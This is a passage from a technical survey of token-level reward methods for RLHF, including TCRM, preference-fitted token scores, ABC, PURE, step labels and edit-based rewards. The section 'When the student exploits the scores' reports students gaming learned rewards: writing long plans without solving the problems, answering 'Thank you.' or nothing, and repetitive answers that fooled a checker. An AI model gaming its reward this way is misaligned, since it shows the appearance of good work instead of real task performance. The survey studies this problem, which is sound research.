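The first penalty pulls each intermediate score towards the final one. Many responses begin similarly but end differently, so the score with the lowest average penalty is the expected final score. The second penalty pulls each score towards the next, which discourages jumps at tokens that carry no information. These are the two standard ways to train a value model. The first uses the final outcome as the target, as with λ = 1, and the second bootstraps from the next prediction. Both penalties adjust only the earlier score in each pair, so that the final score doesn't drift towards the earlier ones.

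Nikulkov trained models on 80,000 preference pairs and held back a tenth for testing. The "halfway" columns show how often a model picked the better of two responses when given only the first half of each.

| Base model | Standard, complete | TCRM, complete | Standard, halfway | TCRM, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 84.2% | 48.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 86.5% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
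| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 89.7% | 50.4% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 90.4% | 52.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 92.5% | 51.1% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 88.9% |

An ordinary reward model is not a value function, since its accuracy halfway through a response is close to chance for most model sizes. The penalties make it much more like one and barely reduce its accuracy on complete responses. But the benefit depends on the data. A Llama model trained and tested on a different set of preferences, about helpfulness and harmlessness, reached only 66.1% accuracy halfway through and 72.5% on complete responses. Penalties that are too strong also reduce accuracy. With the first penalty alone at a weight of 1, accuracy on complete responses fell from 92.6% to 72.8%.

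TCRM scores can locate mistakes. When a response listing Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8, the score dropped sharply at that token and partly recovered as the later numbers were right. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. A version of TCRM trained on mathematics with only final-answer labels had an average F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy on flawed and correct solutions) of 44.9, compared with 43.2 for the best earlier method using the same kind of labels. Training on labels for each step still works much better, with a 7-billion-parameter model reaching 73.5.

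In the last experiment, TCRM served as both reward model and value model in PPO with Llama 3.1 8B. Freezing it in both roles removed the separate value model, which cut peak memory from 75.1 to 54.8 gigabytes and the time per step from 66.4 to 54.1 seconds. A variant that trained a small add-on to the frozen model saved as much memory but no time. An AI judge preferred this variant's responses in 33.7% of cases and ordinary PPO's in 34.3%. The remaining cases were ties or depended on the order in which the responses were presented. The only evidence that the fully frozen version matches ordinary PPO is the scores of another reward model.

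These runs show a saving in computation, not better credit assignment, because Nikulkov set λ to 1 and the token values therefore served only as a baseline. The scores are also only approximate expectations. They start too low for good responses and too high for bad ones, and they reflect how responses in the training data tend to continue, which may differ from how the current student would continue them. The responses had at most 1,024 tokens, so it isn't clear that a frozen value model would work for long reasoning, where Yuan and colleagues found the worst failures.

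### When a critic is worth its cost

Most comparisons of PPO and GRPO use a single batch size. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, varied it across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Their analysis asks how closely the update from a batch of B responses points in the ideal direction, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

alignment ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

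Here ν measures noise, which larger batches reduce. Bias sets c, the ceiling on alignment, and larger batches don't raise it. A critic lowers ν, but bootstrapping from its mistakes also lowers c. Suppose c is 0.8 and ν is 1,000 with a critic, while c is 1 and ν is 4,000 without one. At a batch size of 100, the update with the critic is better aligned (0.24 against 0.16), but at 100,000 it is worse (0.80 against 0.98). The two updates are equally well aligned at a batch size of about 4,300.

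The experiments followed this pattern. In mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, PPO generally led with small batches. GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic once batches reached 1,024 responses per update. It matched the two versions that relied less on the critic once batches reached 1,024 and 256 responses, respectively. With agents using a computer terminal, in contexts of up to 65,536 tokens, PPO kept its lead until 2,048 responses, the largest batch tested. That result comes from one training run per setting, but it fits the theory that longer responses make updates noisier.

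Critics were worth their extra computation mainly at small budgets, and once GRPO had caught up, it required less computation. Wei and colleagues also pretrained their critics in the mathematics runs and gave critics information hidden from the student, such as the reference answer. Developers who can't provide these advantages can expect a critic to be worthwhile less often. The case for a critic is strongest for long agent tasks, where each rollout takes a lot of computation and large batches may be infeasible.

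## Token rewards inferred from preferences between whole responses

A value model predicts how good the finished response will be, while a token reward model scores each token. People can compare two summaries fairly easily, but few could say how much a single word contributed to the quality of either. Developers can get token rewards by having annotators mark faulty passages or by deriving them from a DPO model, but they can also infer them from comparisons of whole responses.

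### Fitting token scores to a ranking

The central example is preference-grounded guidance, the method that Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023. Their reward model reads a prefix s and gives a token a the score r(s, a), between 0 and 1. An aggregation function f, such as the sum or the average, combines the n scores in a response y into one response score:

e(y) = f(r(s₁, y₁), …, r(sₙ, yₙ))

Training then fits e to the preferences. For two responses, the Bradley–Terry model, which RLHF reward models also use, gives the probability that the first one wins as

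P(y¹ ≻ y²) = exp e(y¹) / [exp e(y¹) + exp e(y²)]

The loss is −log P for the order the judge chose. The Plackett–Luce model extends this to K responses ranked from best to worst. It picks the best of all K, then the best of the rest, and so on:

P(ranking) = ∏ₖ [exp e(yᵏ) / Σ_{i≥k} exp e(yⁱ)]

For three responses with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of that order is 0.67 × 0.73, or 0.49.

The judge compares whole responses, so differences between token scores have to come from many comparisons. If f is the sum, a single comparison raises the score of every token in the preferred response equally and lowers the score of every token in the rejected one equally. Suppose the judge prefers "2 × 3 = 6, 5 + 6 = 11" to "5 + 2 = 7, 7 × 3 = 21". This comparison lowers the score of the correct "7 × 3 = 21" as much as that of the mistaken "5 + 2 = 7". But the same network scores all responses,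 so undeserved changes tend to cancel out over many comparisons, as they do in response-level training. Adding before multiplying seldom appears in preferred responses, so its score stays low.

### Why the aggregation function matters

Reinforcement learning normally sums rewards, but a sum of positive scores favours long responses. Suppose a good answer has two tokens that each score 0.9, and a mediocre answer has six that each score 0.4. The sums are 1.8 and 2.4, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the good answer only a 35% chance of being preferred. To fit a preference for the good answer, the reward model would have to distort its token scores.

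Averaging avoids this. Yang and colleagues define the average as

e(y) = (C/n) Σₜ r(sₜ, yₜ)

where C is the mean length of the responses being compared, which keeps the result on the scale of a sum. In the example C is 4, so the response scores are 3.6 and 1.6, and the better answer's chance of winning rises to 88%.

They also tried a soft maximum, for tasks where one key token can matter more than several mediocre ones:

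e(y) = Cβ log Σₜ exp(r(sₜ, yₜ)/β)

A soft minimum uses the same formula with −β in place of β. When β is small, the highest or lowest score determines the result. The experiments used β = 2. At that value, the best possible token counts only 1.65 times as much as the worst possible one in the soft maximum, so the soft maximum behaves more like an average. Unlike an average, both the soft maximum and the soft minimum depend on response length. If every token scores r, the soft maximum is C(r + β log n), which favours longer responses, and the soft minimum is C(r − β log n), which favours shorter ones.

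The later paper *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) also averages token scores over response length when fitting them to preferences, and then uses the scores in PPO.

### Training the reward model and the student in turn

A reward model can become less reliable as the student's writing changes. Yang and colleagues therefore alternate between training the two models:

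1. The student writes several responses to the same prompt.
2. A judge ranks them.
3. The reward model fits its response scores to the ranking.
4. The student trains on the token scores for a while, and the cycle repeats.

The reward model is retrained only during the first half of the student's training. In preliminary tests, this saved 25% to 30% of the computation with little loss of quality.

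The student's update depends on whether good example responses are available. Without them, the student samples tokens and learns by REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with an added entropy term:

r(sₜ, yₜ) ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ) + α ∇ H(π(· | sₜ))

The coefficient cₜ is the token's score. H is entropy, which measures how evenly the student spreads its probability over the next token. The entropy term, weighted by α, discourages the student from settling on one text too early. Since no score is negative, sampling a token never makes it less likely. But tokens with higher scores get larger increases, so on average they gain probability at the expense of the others. The update doesn't use the scores of later tokens, so it works only if the reward model has credited the right token.

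With example responses, the student minimises a weighted version of the SFT loss:

−Σₜ wₜ log π(yₜ | sₜ), where wₜ = r(sₜ, yₜ) / Σᵢ r(sᵢ, yᵢ)

If an example's three tokens score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their weights are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Tokens that the reward model scores higher therefore count more in the student's training. As in ordinary SFT, the student trains only on prefixes from the examples.

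### Results on prompts and summaries

Both original experiments used an automatic measure of quality instead of human judges. The first task was to write a five-token prompt that would help a frozen language model classify texts, with only 16 labelled examples per class for training. The main baseline, RLPrompt, learned from a reward for the whole prompt. The table shows classification accuracy, with standard deviations, on two sets of reviews (SST-2 and Yelp) and one set of news articles.

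| Training signal | SST-2 | Yelp | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt (RLPrompt) | 90.5% ± 1.5 | 94.2% ± 0.7 | 79.7% ± 2.1 |
| Tokens, average or sum | 92.6% ± 1.7 | 94.7% ± 0.6 | 82.8% ± 1.5 |
| Tokens, soft minimum | 91.9% ± 1.8 | 94.4% ± 0.8 | 82.4% ± 1.1 |
| Tokens, soft maximum | 91.2% ± 2.5 | 94.8% ± 0.5 | 83.3% ± 1.4 |

The average and the sum are equivalent here because all the prompts have the same length. The aggregation functions gave similar results, as we would expect with β = 2.

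On SST-2, averaged token rewards beat RLPrompt by 2.1 points with 5-token prompts, 10.2 with 10 tokens and 15.7 with 20. This fits the idea that a single reward becomes harder to learn from as text gets longer, although Yang and colleagues did not tune either method for longer prompts. Accuracy with averaged token rewards also fell, to 80.9% with 20 tokens, and most of the long prompts it produced repeated words such as "Movie" many times. Perhaps the reward model kept scoring a useful keyword highly after repeating it had stopped helping.

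A small T5 model was trained with the weighted loss to summarize news. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many words a summary shares with a human-written one.

| Method | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.88 | 31.79 |
| SFT, then PPO | 39.17 | 28.24 |
| Token rewards, sum | 40.70 | 33.27 |
| Token rewards, average | 40.94 | 33.62 |
| Token rewards, soft minimum | 40.78 | 33.57 |
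| Token rewards, soft maximum | 39.98 | 32.50 |

Averaging beat summing by 0.24 and 0.35 points. The difference is probably real, since the standard deviations were below 0.1 for both, but the length bias did little harm on this task. The soft maximum did worst of the four. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because a few keywords can't identify a good summary, but the soft maximum's preference for longer text may also have contributed.

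In the most direct test of token-level guidance, a single learned score for each response replaced the token scores. The average of three ROUGE measures fell from 32.63 to 31.69 on CNN/DailyMail and from 23.71 to 22.55 on XSum. In a separate test with a larger T5 model, 20 people rated summaries of 100 articles. The student trained with token rewards averaged 3.61 out of 5, compared with 3.29 for the best baseline and 3.88 for the human-written summaries.

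### From tokens to segments

These experiments used small models and did not use token rewards in PPO. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied PPO to larger models and argued that tokens are too small to score well. Tokenizers produce fragments such as "Brit" and "redd", whose contribution depends on what follows, but a reward model that reads left to right has to score each fragment before it sees the rest of the word.

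The reward model scores segments of a response. A new segment starts wherever the entropy of the SFT model's next-token probabilities exceeds 1.75, which is about the entropy of a choice among six equally likely tokens (1.79 in natural logarithms). The start of a phrase is usually harder to predict than the rest of it, so the segments tend to be phrases, some of them around 20 tokens long. Training averages the segment scores in each response and fits the averages to preferences with the Bradley–Terry loss. PPO then gives each token an equal share of its segment's score.

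The table compares students trained by PPO with rewards for whole responses, tokens or segments. GPT-4o was the judge on both benchmarks. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are win rates that, unlike the Arena-Hard figures, correct for response length. Yang and colleagues added the Llama-3.1 results to their paper in January 2025.

| Starting model | Benchmark | Before PPO | Whole response | Token | Segment |
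|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | – | 40.77% | 45.81% | – |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | Arena-Hard | – | 36.6% | 49.3% | – |
| Llama-3 8B SFT | AlpacaEval 2 | 16.31% | 21.20% | 23.84% | 25.11% |
| Llama-3 8B SFT | Arena-Hard | 10.4% | 18.7% | 26.0% | 30.4% |
| Phi3.1-mini SFT | AlpacaEval 2 | 14.93% | 19.39% | 22.48% | 26.19% |
| Phi3.1-mini SFT | Arena-Hard | 14.5% | 19.5% | 23.2% | 28.5% |
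| Phi3-mini Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 18.89% | 27.05% | 27.82% | 31.05% |
| Phi3-mini Instruct | Arena-Hard | 25.1% | 31.3% | 27.2% | 34.0% |

Token rewards beat whole-response rewards in seven of the eight comparisons, and segment rewards did best wherever the researchers tried them. The gaps on Arena-Hard may partly reflect response length, so the smaller gaps on AlpacaEval 2 are better evidence. On Arena-Hard, the token-reward student scored higher than the whole-response student with Llama-3 8B, where its responses were longer (622 tokens on average against 513), and lower with Phi3-mini, where they were shorter (533 against 623).

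The advantage of segments also depends on how PPO rescales the rewards. Segment scores vary systematically with the segment's position in the response, so Yin and colleagues standardize each score using the mean and standard deviation estimated for its relative position. When they used one mean and one standard deviation for all positions, Phi3-mini scored 17.34% on AlpacaEval 2, lower than before training.

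Two further tests with Phi3-mini show that the gain came from giving rewards at the right places within a response, not from scoring whole responses better. When an ordinary reward model scored the segments, the result was only 14.39%, as we might expect from a model that is unreliable on unfinished text. When the segment reward model gave only one score per response, the result was 27.15%, almost the same as with an ordinary reward model scoring whole responses.

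### Dividing up an existing score

Attention-based credit (ABC) needs no new reward model. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from an ordinary one, which calculates its score at the end of the response. To do so, it combines information from earlier tokens using attention weights. ABC averages these weights in the model's last layer and rescales them so that they add up to 1 over the response. If R is the response's score and uₜ is token t's share, the token's reward is

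βuₜR

where β is between 0 and 1, and the last token also gets the remaining (1 − β)R. The reward model has already calculated the weights, so ABC adds almost no computation.

The table shows the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals. It includes a simple alternative that divides the score evenly among the tokens.

| Task | Whole-response reward | Even split | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
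| Positive film reviews (GPT-2) | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries (GPT-J) | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue (OpenLLaMA 7B) | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

Attention clearly helped on film reviews, but in dialogue the even split achieved 86% of ABC's improvement without any information about which tokens mattered. With longer film reviews, training on whole-response rewards often became unstable, while ABC and the even split remained stable. Spreading a reward across tokens can therefore help even when the division is arbitrary. An automatic judge preferred ABC's dialogue responses to those from ordinary RLHF 69% of the time, but that comparison did not include the even split.

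Other evidence suggests that attention is a poor guide to credit. ABC did worse than ordinary PPO on question answering in *RED* (2024), a paper on another way of redistributing rewards. On ProcessBench, the test of finding a solution's first wrong step, Nikulkov reports F1 scores of 24.7 for ABC and 44.9 for TCRM. Attention weights are also never negative, so all tokens in a response get rewards of the same sign. If "5 + 2 = 7, 7 × 3 = 21" has a negative score, the correct multiplication gets a penalty too.

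Chan and colleagues prove that ABC leaves the best policy unchanged, mainly because the shares add up to 1, so every response keeps its total reward. An arbitrary division of the reward would also preserve the total, so the proof is not evidence that ABC credits the right tokens.

The proof also doesn't guarantee that PPO will find the best policy. PPO normally credits a token with the rewards from that point on, because a token can't affect earlier rewards. Under ABC, a token can change the rewards of earlier tokens, because each of those rewards is a share of the final score. If β is 1 and 80% of the attention falls on text before the last calculation, that calculation gets credit for at most 20% of the score, even if it decides whether the answer is right. A smaller β weakens this effect, because the last token then gets part of the score directly.

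### Many scorings fit the same rankings

Preferences between whole responses can't determine the token rewards uniquely. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that different reward functions can produce exactly the same comparisons, so even unlimited data can't tell them apart. Here are two ways to score the wrong answer to the sum:

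| Text added | Scoring A | Scoring B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + 2 | −1 | 0 |
| = 7, 7 × 3 = | 0 | 0 |
| 21 | 0 | −1 |

Scorings A and B both add up to −1, so they predict the same preference between responses, even though A penalizes the mistake and B penalizes the final answer.

The general form of this change is potential shaping:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the prefix after adding token a, and Φ is any function of the prefix that is zero at the start and end of the response. Each value of Φ added at one token is subtracted at the next, so the total stays the same. To get from scoring A to scoring B, we set Φ to 1 after "5 + 2" and keep it at 1 until the final answer. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, apart from rescaling, this is the only kind of change that keeps the totals in proportion for all sequences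 from a given starting point.

The ambiguity does little harm if the student trains on the total, because potential shaping never changes the best policy. It matters much more for the REINFORCE update above, which uses only each token's own score. Scoring A would train the student to avoid "5 + 2", while scoring B would only train it to avoid "21".

Averaging also leaves the overall level of the scores undetermined. Adding 0.1 to every token's score raises every response's average by 0.1, so the fit to the preferences doesn't change. But if PPO then sums the scores, a 500-token response gains 50 and a 100-token response gains only 10, so the length bias returns. Subtracting the mean score at each position, as Yin and colleagues do, largely removes this effect.

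Comparing short fragments instead of complete sequences can cause more serious problems. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives examples in which a reward function fits every preference between fragments perfectly but has a different best policy from the true reward function.

The data can't determine which scoring is right, so the choice depends on the design of the reward model and its training. Nikulkov notes that the loss used by Yang and colleagues doesn't require consistency between the scores of successive tokens. TCRM's penalties add this consistency by making each prefix's score predict the final one. According to *ShapE-GRPO* (2026), many other methods divide a response's reward using rules of thumb that have no unique justification.

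*SCAR* (2025) uses the Shapley value, a more principled rule from game theory. Each unit of text, such as a token or phrase, gets the average change in score from adding it, over all the orders in which the units could be added. The values add up to the response's score, and unlike attention shares, some can be positive and others negative. Zhang, whose thesis proposal includes SCAR, presents it as a way to avoid unreliable scores for unfinished text. But calculating a Shapley value requires scoring the response with some units missing, and such text may be as unlike the reward model's training data as unfinished text is.

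### When the student exploits the scores

Errors in token rewards do more harm when training adds the rewards up, because the student can receive the same undeserved reward many times. In one example from Yin and colleagues, a response about earthquakes repeated its last sentence several times. The token reward model still gave some of the repeated words high scores, while the segment model scored the repetitions consistently low.

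Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, studied this problem in mathematics. They trained their reward model on human labels for each reasoning step rather than on preferences, but summing causes the same problem with any learned rewards. When they summed the rewards, the student learned to plan at length without solving the math problems, because steps that only discussed a problem earned high rewards and attempts to solve it risked penalties.

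Their method, PURE, values a response by its worst step. It gives the worst step's reward to that step and every step before it, and zero to later steps. The table shows these rewards for a made-up example, before any baseline is subtracted.

| Step | Step reward | Credit with sums | Credit with PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| Plans a solution | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
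| Makes a mistake | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Finishes the calculation | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

With sums, even the mistake gets positive credit because of the step after it. Three more planning steps worth 0.7 each would raise the response's total by 2.1 but leave its minimum unchanged. In practice, PURE approximates the minimum by multiplying each reward rᵢ by

exp(−rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/τ)

With τ = 0.1, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest reward. The usual code for summing rewards then works without further changes.

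Cheng and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 39.5% accuracy on five benchmarks before training. When rewards were summed, training collapsed at step 25, and average accuracy had fallen to about 30% by step 80. PURE raised average accuracy to 49.3%, similar to the 48.3% from rewarding only right answers. It needed about 30% as many steps as that method to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500, one of the benchmarks.

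PURE delayed exploitation of the reward model but did not prevent it. Around step 270, the learned reward kept rising while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The student had begun to write "Thank you." or nothing. Such a response contains no bad step, and the reward model can't detect that no solution will follow. The same thing happened in every run that relied on learned rewards alone.

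Rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised average accuracy to 53.3%. Most of that gain came from AMC23, a benchmark of 40 problems, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average on the other four benchmarks rose by only 0.6 points, so the evidence for greater stability is stronger than the evidence for greater accuracy with this model.

Even this mixture failed when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the learned rewards in a run with Qwen2.5-7B. At step 361, the answer checker began to accept long, repetitive responses as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

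## Token rewards from marked errors and edits

Comparing whole responses doesn't show which tokens are at fault. An annotator can show this by marking the faulty passage or by correcting it, since the changed words indicate where the fault was. The best-known early projects, from 2023, paid people to do this. Later methods mostly use language models, which is cheaper, but it is less clear how far their marks can be trusted.

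### Errors marked by people

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked crowd workers to mark three kinds of error in short answers based on Wikipedia passages: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; incorrect or unverifiable facts; and missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each category. The relevance model scores each sub-sentence (a piece of text between commas or semicolons), the factual model scores each sentence, and the completeness model scores the whole answer. The first two give +1 if they find no error and −1 if they find one.

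PPO multiplies each of these scores by a weight for its category, then adds it at the last token of the segment. In one illustration, the student writes that water takes longer to boil at high altitudes, which is relevant but false. With weights of 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for facts, that sentence gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The next sentence correctly states that water boils at a lower temperature there, so it gets 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, plus 0.3 for completeness because it ends the answer. A preference-based reward model gives the whole answer a single score of −0.35.

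Marking the errors in one answer took a worker about 6 minutes, the same as comparing four answers to the same question. Writing an answer from scratch took about 15 minutes in an earlier project.

With T5-large as the student, fine-grained feedback led to fewer errors of both marked kinds than preference-based RLHF, which had increased irrelevance and repetition compared with SFT alone. On 200 test questions, evaluators judged the fine-grained student's answer more complete than the RLHF student's in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. They preferred it overall in 61 cases and the RLHF student's answer in 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

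A second experiment isolated the effect of scoring more often. The same toxicity classifier scored either the finished text or the change in toxicity after each sentence. The highest toxicity among four samples averaged 0.130 with one score per text and 0.081 with a score per sentence.

Separate reward models also let the developer adjust the balance between categories, but the categories trade off against each other. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance model, answers became about three quarters longer because the student copied material from the passages.

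### Labels for each reasoning step

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had labellers rate each step of a mathematical solution as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first wrong step. The dataset has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

The team trained a reward model to predict whether each step was correct, and scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities. Three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give a score of 0.16, so one doubtful step gives the whole solution a low score. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 1,860 solutions per problem gave the right answer to 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, choosing among 100 solutions answered 72.9% of questions correctly, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers.

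These experiments tested selection among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues chose not to train the model that wrote them with reinforcement learning, so the results show that step labels produce a better reward model but don't directly show whether they produce a better student. The two reward models also learned from different solutions. In a smaller experiment, both kinds learned from the same solutions and step labels still did better, though the labels came from the large reward model instead of people. Later methods did train students on step labels, including PURE in the previous section, where the student eventually learned to exploit the reward model.

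### Good and bad passages named by a language model

DRLC, a method later renamed RELC, replaces the annotator with a language model. Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, gave this critic a description of the task, a few worked examples and the student's text, sometimes with the text's overall reward. The critic names the good and bad passages. Every token in a good passage gets +1, every token in a bad one gets −1, and the rest get 0. PPO then maximises

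rₜ = r_task + α r_critic

where the task reward arrives only at the last token and α is between 0.1 and 0.5, depending on the task. Long passages count for more than short ones. With α at 0.2, ten tokens of praise add 2 points, which would cancel the task reward of −2 in one of the paper's examples.

| Task | Student | Critic | Measure | PPO | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | GPT-2 large | GPT-3.5 | Positive continuations of negative prompts | 43.1% | 59.1% |
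| Detoxification | GPT-2 large | GPT-3.5 | Chance of a toxic text in 25 attempts | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| Detoxification | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B | Chance of a toxic text in 25 attempts | 12.5% | 3.7% |
| Summarisation | GPT-2 large | GPT-3.5 | Reward-model score | 3.25 | 3.88 |
| Summarisation | GPT-2 large | GPT-3.5 | ROUGE-1 | 30.8 | 29.3 |

The Llama 2 result is the most informative because the same model was both student and critic, so the gain can't come from a stronger model's knowledge. The PPO figures for sentiment and for GPT-2 detoxification come from an earlier paper. The summarisation score comes from the reward model used in training, so a student can learn to raise it without writing better summaries, but human raters also preferred the new summaries on coverage, coherence and factuality.

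When Cao and colleagues gave the critic's rewards to the same share of tokens chosen at random, the improvement over PPO disappeared. This is better evidence that the placement of credit matters than the ABC results are, since splitting the reward evenly achieved most of ABC's gain in dialogue. But the control used detoxification, where the fault is unusually easy to find because it is the toxic word itself. In mathematics, a wrong answer usually comes from an earlier mistake.

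Translation is similar to detoxification in this respect, and it already had tools for marking errors. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and Vareta, 2024) used xCOMET, a model that marks errors in a translation and rates their severity, and turned the ratings into token rewards. This produced better translations than the baselines in both automatic and human evaluation.

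### Labels from minimal edits

Instead of asking for marks, a developer can ask for a correction that changes as little as possible. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, had Claude 2 edit the less preferred response in each pair of a preference dataset. Their reward model averages token scores and fits the averages to the preference for the edited version, as in the previous section. If the two versions have the same length n and the unchanged tokens keep their scores, those tokens cancel out:

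e(edited) − e(original) = (1/n) × (sum of new tokens' scores − sum of replaced tokens' scores)

The comparison then trains the reward model only on the words that changed. In practice, the scores of unchanged tokens cancel only approximately, because a token after an edit has a different prefix and may get a different score.

The student, LLaMA-7B, won 51.6% of comparisons with a reference model when it trained on token rewards, compared with 46.5% for ordinary PPO. Most of the gain came from the edited data, since training on the same data with one reward per response gave a win rate of 51.2%. Each win rate has a margin of 1.8 points. Token rewards halved the time PPO took to reach its best performance, from four hours to two. Claude made the edits and a Claude model judged the comparisons, so the judge may have favoured students trained on those edits.

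*TLCR* (2024) turns edits into explicit labels. GPT-4 reads a preferred and a rejected response, then improves the rejected one with minimal changes. An algorithm finds the smallest set of insertions, deletions and substitutions between the two versions. Tokens that GPT-4 removed or replaced count as negative, the tokens it added count as positive, and the rest are neutral. A classifier learns to predict D, the probability that a token is positive, with a target of 0.5 for neutral tokens. During PPO, the token's reward is

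rₜ = 2D − 1

A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of 0.8, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0. Earlier methods used fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1, which penalize a doubtful word choice as much as an obvious falsehood.

The table shows scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 rates. The student was Llama-2-7B.

| Training signal | MT-Bench |
|---|---|
| SFT | 3.90 |
| PPO, response rewards from edited pairs | 4.21 |
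| DPO | 4.33 |
| PPO, response rewards from original pairs | 4.68 |
| PPO, fixed token rewards | 4.89 |
| PPO, graded token rewards | 5.04 |

The difference between fixed and graded rewards is small for a benchmark of this size. On AlpacaEval's 805 questions, however, GPT-4 preferred the student trained with graded rewards 60.8% of the time, which is unlikely to be due to chance. This version of AlpacaEval doesn't correct for response length.

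With response-level rewards, edited pairs did better than the original pairs in Xu and colleagues' experiments but worse in *TLCR*. The two papers used different models, datasets and editing instructions, so either result could depend on its setting.

*TLCR* also shows why training needs both positive and negative rewards. Without negative rewards, the student wrote longer responses because these collected more positive tokens, and without positive rewards, it wrote shorter ones because these drew fewer penalties.

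### Rewriting wrong solutions

*Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces RLMEC, which uses a rewriter model to reward a student model's individual tokens. The rewriter learns from Claude 2 examples to find the first wrong step in a solution and rewrite the rest with few changes. It also sees a correct solution. Each student token's reward is the probability the rewriter gives it, minus 0.5. In a wrong solution, the method limits rewards to between −0.1 and 0, so a token with a probability of 0.45 gets −0.05, one below 0.4 gets −0.1, and one above 0.5 gets 0. In a right solution, rewards lie between 0 and 0.5. The student also trains directly on the rewritten solutions, with extra weight on the edited tokens.

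| Training of the 13-billion-parameter student | Question answering | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 64.6% | 40.9% |
| DPO | 66.4% | 30.1% |
| SFT on right and rewritten solutions | 66.3% | 43.0% |
| RLMEC | 68.6% | 44.3% |

RLMEC beats imitating the rewritten solutions by only 1.3 to 2.3 points. The ablation suggests that the token rewards contribute little by themselves. Replacing them with ordinary rewards lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 0.7 points on three benchmarks and raised it by 0.2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Removing the imitation term cut accuracy on GSM8K from 58.2% to 7.4%, so the student seems to have needed the corrected text much more than the token rewards that marked errors in the original.

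### Credit from a judge's gradients

A judge that only answers yes or no must still base its verdict on particular words. Grad2Reward, a method from February 2026, tries to recover which ones. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, used it for open-ended tasks such as medical advice, where each question comes with a list of weighted criteria. The judge is a frozen copy of the student, and the calculation has three steps:

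1. The judge reads the response and decides whether it meets a criterion.
2. For each token, the method takes the gradient of the verdict's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model). The product of gradient and embedding estimates how much the log-probability would fall if the embedding were zero.
3. A softmax turns these scores into shares of the criterion's weight. At a temperature of 1, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get 67%, 24% and 9%.

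The calculation takes one backward pass per criterion but requires access to the judge's weights. It gives only a linear estimate, and an embedding of zero never occurs in ordinary text.

Grad2Reward beat GRPO in all twelve combinations of three students and four benchmarks, by an average of 2.8 points with a larger Qwen model as the grader. It beat RuscaRL, a stronger method that gives one reward per response, in ten of the twelve, by an average of 1.3 points. It matched GRPO's results in just over half as many training steps. For the 1.5-billion-parameter student, using a 30-billion-parameter judge instead of a copy of the student improved the average by less than a point.

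These gains should be interpreted with some caution because of how the method calculates advantages. It credits each token with the sum of all rewards from that point on, and uses one average over all positions as the baseline. If every response in a group has four tokens, each with a reward of 0.25, the totals from each token onwards are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and their average is 0.625. Training therefore promotes the first two tokens and suppresses the last two, although none is better than the others.

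The ablation is some evidence that this pattern isn't the source of the gains. Versions that used only gradient size have the same pattern, but with the smallest student they averaged 41.3% and 41.9%, about the same as GRPO's 41.7%. The full method averaged 44.6%. The paper's ablation table makes the simpler versions look better next to GRPO than they were, because its GRPO row repeats the untrained model's scores.

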